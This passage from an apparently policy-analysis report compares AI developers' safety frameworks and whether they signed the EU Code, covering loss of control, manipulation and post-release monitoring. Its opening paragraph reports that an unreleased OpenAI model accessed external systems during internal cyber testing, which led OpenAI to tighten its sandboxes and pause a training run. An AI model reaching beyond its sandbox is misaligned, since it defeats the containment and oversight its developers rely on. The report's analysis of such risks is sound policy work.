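An incident had a more visible effect on OpenAI's safety practices than the regulator did. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. In response, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It also began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework. eWeek attributes these changes to the incident and does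 not mention the Code.

### Does signing predict how seriously a company treats the risk?

Ten companies are too few for a statistical answer, and they differ in much more than whether they signed the Code, but grouping them is still informative. All five American companies with a framework that names loss of control or misalignment are exposed to Californian law, and one of them, Meta, did not sign. The three companies without a full public framework, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are all based outside the United States, and one of them signed.

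A company's location therefore predicts whether its framework names loss of control at least as well as whether it signed the Code. Location does not fully explain the pattern either, since Microsoft and Amazon are American and did not name the risk in the versions that METR compared, while Naver, a South Korean company, did. Twenty companies had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI to publish frameworks, well before either law applied.

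The announcements by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that companies with strong safety practices were more willing to sign the Code. If so, signatories would look better than non-signatories even if the Code changed nothing.

Signing the Code seems to have made more difference to how developers treat harmful manipulation than to how they treat loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cover manipulation in their current frameworks, but Meta, which did not sign, leaves it out. However, OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and argues, much as Microsoft did in April 2025, that companies can best deal with many of these risks at the system level, by monitoring a model after release. By contrast, it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control before deployment.
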